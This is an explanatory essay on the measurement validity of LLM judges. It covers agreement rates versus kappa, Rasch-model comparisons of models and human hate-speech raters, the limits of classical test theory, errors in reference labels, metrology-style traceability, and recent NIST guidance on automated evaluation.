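Correcting a model's readings with human labels aligns them with those labels, including any mistakes the labels contain. The early case for LLM judges also took human verdicts as the standard. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that a strong LLM judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which suggested that it could stand in for them.

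This finding is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Suppose two people each label 90% of texts correctly as harmful or harmless, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree on 82% of texts, made up of the 81% they both label correctly and the 1% they both label incorrectly.

Now suppose a judge also agrees with one of them on 82 of 100 texts. Its accuracy could be as high as 92% or as low as 72%, depending on how many of the person's ten mistakes are among the 18 disagreements. If all ten are, the judge is wrong on only the other eight. If none are, the judge repeats all ten mistakes and adds 18 of its own.

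### What an agreement rate leaves out

*Reliability without Validity* compared 21 judges with the reference labels of three benchmarks, using about 541,000 verdicts from March and April 2026. Two of the three are MT-Bench, which records which of two chatbot answers experts preferred, and JudgeBench, which records which answer is objectively correct. The researchers computed both the plain agreement rate and Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance in the same way as Goel and colleagues' similarity measure. κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

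| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench | Consistency over repeated runs, JudgeBench | Verdicts that change with answer order, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 25% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 37% |

For every judge on MT-Bench, κ was 34 to 41 points below the agreement rate. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation, accounts for only part of this gap. If three verdicts are equally likely, expected chance agreement is one third, so an agreement rate of 85% gives a κ of 0.78, which is only about 7 points lower.

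Ties probably explain much of the rest. The agreement rates leave out pairs that people called a tie, while the κ values apparently include them. Suppose people call 24% of pairs a tie, as they did in Soumik's sample, and the judge never does. If the judge agrees with people on 85% of the other pairs, it agrees with them on only 65% of all pairs. Agreement expected by chance is 38%, so κ is 0.43, within the range the researchers found. A judge that never calls ties may be fine for a developer who always needs a winner, but not for one who wants to know whether two chatbots are equally good.

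Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest κ on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench. It agreed with MT-Bench's preference labels almost as closely as Claude Opus 4.6 did, although Opus was far better at recognising the correct answers in JudgeBench. Validating a judge against one set of human labels supports using it to measure the property those labels record, but may reveal little about how well it measures other properties.

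Consistency does not establish validity either. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge over repeated runs on JudgeBench, yet more than a third of its verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. The researchers switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, so some judges may do better in ordinary use.

### Placing models among human raters

Psychometrics, the study of measurement in psychology and education, has long dealt with examiners who differ in strictness. One of its tools, the Rasch model, estimates each rater's strictness separately from the quality of the work. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used it to compare language models with people who had rated hate speech.

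Their data came from a corpus of 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people had rated on ten questions. The questions range from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. For each question, the model describes the odds that a rater picks answer k instead of the next milder answer:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, α the severity of the rater, and τₖ the height of the step to answer k. A more severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful. If an average rater is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, a rater one unit more severe chooses the more hateful of the two 27% of the time.

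Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, then placed nine language models on that scale. All nine flagged hatefulness more readily than the median person. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag it less readily, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general index of capability.

One offset per model is not enough to convert the models' ratings, because the models differ from people in more than severity. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the ratings departed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. All nine models were more likely than predicted to answer yes when asked directly whether a comment was hate speech. They were generally less likely than predicted to rate a comment as dehumanising its target or calling for violence or genocide.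 After reading the largest disagreements, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the questions about extreme content more literally than people do, and apply the hate speech label more broadly.

The order of the questions also affected the four least capable models. When the question about genocide came first and the mildest question came last, these models were less likely to flag text as hateful. The effect was largest for GPT-OSS 120B. In cases where it had been equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, it now chose the more hateful one about 35% of the time.

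Severity also depended on whom a comment targeted. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than the human scale predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. The Rasch model can't show whether the language models or the human raters are right. The language models may overreact to comments about Muslims, or the raters may have underrated the hostility in them.

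In another analysis, Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the models' ratings alone. It ranked the comments much as the human scale did (a rank correlation of 0.92). But on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the steps between answers were out of order. "Strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree", and often it was not. The models agreed well with each other on the violence question, so a check of agreement alone would have missed this fault. Human raters had also used some of the original scales poorly, and the corpus's creators had already reduced the five answers on genocide to two.

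### Reliability without reference labels

Classical test theory, an older branch of psychometrics, splits each score into a true part and an error. It offers statistics that a team can compute from a judge's verdicts without any reference labels. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, for checklists with yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of answers marked as containing item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. Suppose a judge marks every item correctly, and each of ten items appears in half of the answers, so the sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is 2.5. If the items appear independently, s² is also 2.5 and KR-20 is 0. If some answers are much more complete than others and s² is 5, KR-20 is 0.56.

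Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrated the problem with 210 short answers to science questions. Zhu built each answer from sentences that either stated a checklist item or made a similar but different claim, so the correct verdicts were known without a human labeller. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, and 180 of its outputs contained ten readable verdicts. The table compares Haiku with an error-free scorer at a pass mark of five items out of ten.

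| Statistic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Error-free scorer |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index Φ | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Pass-or-fail decisions that match the truth | 92.8% | 100% |

The error-free scorer does slightly worse than Haiku on two of the statistics, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy. The dependability index compares how far scores lie from the pass mark with how much they vary by item, so it is not a probability of a correct decision. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would get the same result on the whole domain that the checklist items are drawn from. Both help in designing a checklist, but neither measures the judge's mistakes.

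The two KR-20 values are nearly equal partly by luck. If Haiku had made the same number of errors independently, its KR-20 would have averaged 0.470, but errors that recur within an answer can raise the coefficient. In simulations with Haiku's error rate of 4.7%, changing only how much the answers differed in completeness moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

The error rates against the true verdicts are far more informative. Haiku accepted 10.4% of missing items and rejected only 0.1% of those present, so it was too lenient. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those. Counting the 30 unreadable outputs as wrong decisions lowers accuracy at the pass mark of five from 92.8% to 79.5%.

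Zhu concludes that a claim about the judge itself requires correct labels or an experiment that varies the judge's instructions. Such an experiment can show how much the verdicts depend on wording, but it would not detect a mistake that persists under every wording.

### When the reference labels are wrong

Zhu could construct the correct verdicts, but most researchers have to rely on fallible people. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, work out what this does to a measured agreement rate. For two classes, if people mislabel a share e of the texts in each class, their result is

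measured agreement = (1 − 2e) × true accuracy + e + J

J is the extra agreement that arises when the model and the labellers give the same label more often than their accuracy alone would predict, for instance because both misread the same texts. Suppose the labellers' error rate, e, is 10%. A judge that is right 95% of the time and errs independently of the labellers agrees with them 86% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time but makes exactly the labellers' mistakes agrees with them 100% of the time. A developer who chose the judge with the higher agreement would pick the less accurate one.

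Statistical correction based on human labels can't remove the errors in those labels. If 20% of documents are toxic and people label them with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, they will mark 26% as toxic. Prediction-powered inference then gives an estimate close to 26%, and with enough labels its confidence interval will exclude the true 20%.

Cheng and colleagues recommend improving the labels before comparing models. In their procedure, research assistants label a sample independently, discuss their disagreements, and repeat until they agree sufficiently on new texts. They write the final guidelines only after that. Across six tasks, these guidelines raised κ between models and human labels by 0.1 to 0.5 compared with guidelines written in one attempt. The test favours the refined guidelines because the human labels also followed them, so part of the gain comes simply from models and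 people using the same instructions.

These trained annotators also agreed with each other more than crowd workers did, by 0.1 to 0.4. Higher agreement usually means fewer careless mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that the annotators captured the intended concept, because people who decide hard cases together may agree on the wrong label.

### When several labels are defensible

Some texts have no single correct label. Suppose 60% of a large population of raters would call a comment hateful. A majority vote of three raters drawn at random would then mark it hateful with probability

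0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65%

Even if every rater applied their own standard perfectly, two such panels would agree about this comment only 54% of the time, so whether the judge's verdict counts as an error depends on which three people the researchers asked.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling disagreement among annotators. In a prescriptive approach, researchers give annotators rules for the disputed cases and train them to apply the rules consistently. In a descriptive approach, researchers record the disagreement. The measurand can then be the share of some population that would call the comment hateful, which does have a true value. If 60 of 100 raters call the comment hateful, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Researchers still have to choose the population, and Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity labels vary with the annotators' race.

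Bilson and colleagues propose giving a probability for each class. This can represent such a comment, but the same numbers can mean different things. One of their examples is a classifier that detects an irregular heartbeat from a wearable device's signal. If it gives a probability of 60%, the patient either has the condition or does not, and a better test could settle the question. For the comment, asking more raters would only make the estimate of 60% more precise. Bilson and colleagues also discuss summaries such as normalised entropy, which is 0 when one class is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. It is 0.97 for a 60/40 split, whether the split reflects doubt about the correct class or disagreement among raters.

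The standard guides offer little help with class labels. The current metrology vocabulary excludes them from measurement and implies that assigning a class is an "examination", a term it does not define. The companion guides on uncertainty cover classes only when they result from comparing a measured quantity with a limit, such as the permitted amount of mercury in water. According to Bilson and colleagues, the committee is discussing a chapter on class labels for the next edition of the vocabulary, but metrologists still disagree about whether assigning a class counts as measurement.

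Laboratories calibrate with reference materials, which are samples with known properties. ISO 33406, an international standard from 2024, gives practical guidance on reference materials whose known property is a class. Bilson and colleagues explain that the usual traceability rules apply where the class depends on a measured quantity, such as a melting point. Where it depends on comparison with other reference data, the accompanying documents should name that reference. The documentation for a set of texts with agreed labels could likewise state who assigned the labels and under which rubric.

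### A traceability chain for one judge score

Suppose an evaluator publishes the figure that 20% of a chatbot's answers are harmful. The full chain behind it has at least four links.

| Link | What adds uncertainty | How the evaluator could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept to rubric | Several different rubrics fit the word "harmful" | Have independent teams write rubrics and compare the resulting shares |
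| Rubric to human labels | Slips, differences in severity, shared misreadings | Have separate panels label the same answers, though misreadings common to all panels stay hidden |
| Human labels to judge | A small calibration sample, and error rates that differ between kinds of text | Collect a random sample of labels for each chatbot and report intervals |
| Judge to published figure | The choice of questions, prompt and parser, and any change of model version | Vary these choices and report how many outputs the parser rejected |

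A data filter that copies a judge's ratings, like FineWeb-Edu's, adds another link.

To see which link matters most, suppose that equally reasonable rubrics would give shares with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that panels using the same rubric would differ by 3. Calibration with 200 labels adds about 2.2, as it did with prediction-powered inference in the toxicity example. If the three effects are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is

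√(5² + 3² + 2.2²) ≈ 6.2 points

Ten times as many calibration labels would reduce the 2.2 to about 0.7, but would reduce the total only to 5.9. The first two figures are invented, and evaluators rarely estimate them.

The chain for mass starts from a definition that every laboratory shares. Since 2019, the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant. National laboratories can put this definition into practice with a balance that compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. They use the result to calibrate reference weights, other laboratories compare their own weights with these, and eventually a technician checks a shop's scales with a weight calibrated through this chain.

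Every comparison in the calibration chain for a weight concerns mass. The chain for a judge model's score goes from an idea to written instructions, then to people's opinions, then to the model's output, so the property being measured can change along the way. Reference texts can also lose their value once they are public, because developers may train the next judge on them, whereas a reference weight stays useful after thousands of weighings.

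### Whether agreed references would be enough

One view is that metrology applies to text once people agree on references. Bilson and colleagues argue that their framework would let the standard guides cover machine-learning classifiers. The metrology vocabulary already includes properties that depend on a conventional procedure, such as Rockwell hardness, which a machine determines by pressing a point into metal. People can calibrate these machines without a deeper definition of hardness. Similarly, an institute could fix a rubric, a trained panel and a set of labelled texts, and define a harmfulness score as the result of that procedure. The 5-point uncertainty from the choice of rubric would then disappear, because the published figure would refer to only one rubric.

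Critics reply that this changes the question. A reader wants to know how many answers are harmful, and calibration can't show whether the chosen rubric captures that. Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026), in *Validating LLMs in social science*, provide evidence that researchers neglect this problem. They searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used a language model as a measuring instrument, for 50 tasks in total. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers named the concept in a word or short phrase without defining it. In one case, they asked the model only whether a post was offensive. Only four tasks used a prompt with detailed criteria for what to include and exclude.

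In 39 of the 50 tasks, the researchers compared the model's output with reference labels or another method, and in eight they reported no validation. Few used other kinds of evidence, such as whether a score predicts an outcome it should predict. If neither the labellers nor the model were given a definition of "offensive", high agreement between them may mean only that both rely on the word's everyday associations.

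A better definition may not be enough, because the model also has to apply it. Desai and colleagues cite Halterman and Keith, who found that detailed definitions in a prompt sometimes made a model's labels worse. With the hate-speech corpus, models still interpreted some of the questions differently, even though its creators had defined the concept carefully and tested the questions on thousands of people.

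The analogy with hardness supports the critics more than it first appears to, because engineers accept that convention for its help in predicting how a part will wear. A conventional harmfulness score would need similar evidence, for example that answers with high scores lead to more actual harm. Narrow properties, such as whether an answer mentions an expansion valve, are simple to define, so the main task is calibration. If laboratories agreed on a reference for harmfulness or hate, their results would be comparable, but they could all be measuring the wrong thing.

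### What NIST has published and what remains open

In January 2026, NIST's AI centre published draft guidance on testing language models with automated benchmarks. The draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

In February, NIST published a report on statistical models by Keller and colleagues. It recommends estimating each language model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, a method that resembles the Rasch model. NIST's *New Report* describes an application to 22 models that also tested one kind of human label, the question writers' own difficulty ratings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, these ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. People and models may find different questions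 hard, or the question writers may have misjudged the difficulty even for people.

Another NIST draft, from August, proposes a framework for building tests of AI systems, and NIST asked for comments on the definitions of basic terms such as "testing" and "evaluation". In November, NIST requested comments on a draft about uplift, or how much a system improves what people can do (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

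In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes that includes the United States, published more specific advice on automated grading. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators define the property precisely in advance, compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample, and check the grader for bias. It also warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards properties that are easy for a machine to score.

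Keller and colleagues' list for NIST includes basic open questions about these instruments: when AI systems should evaluate other AI systems at all, how best to validate an LLM judge, and when a model's hidden activations can support more reliable measurements than its outputs alone. Activations pose an additional calibration problem because people can grade the same answers as a judge, but they cannot read a vector of activations and say what it should have been. Researchers must check these readings indirectly, against labels for the text or against differences they introduced themselves.
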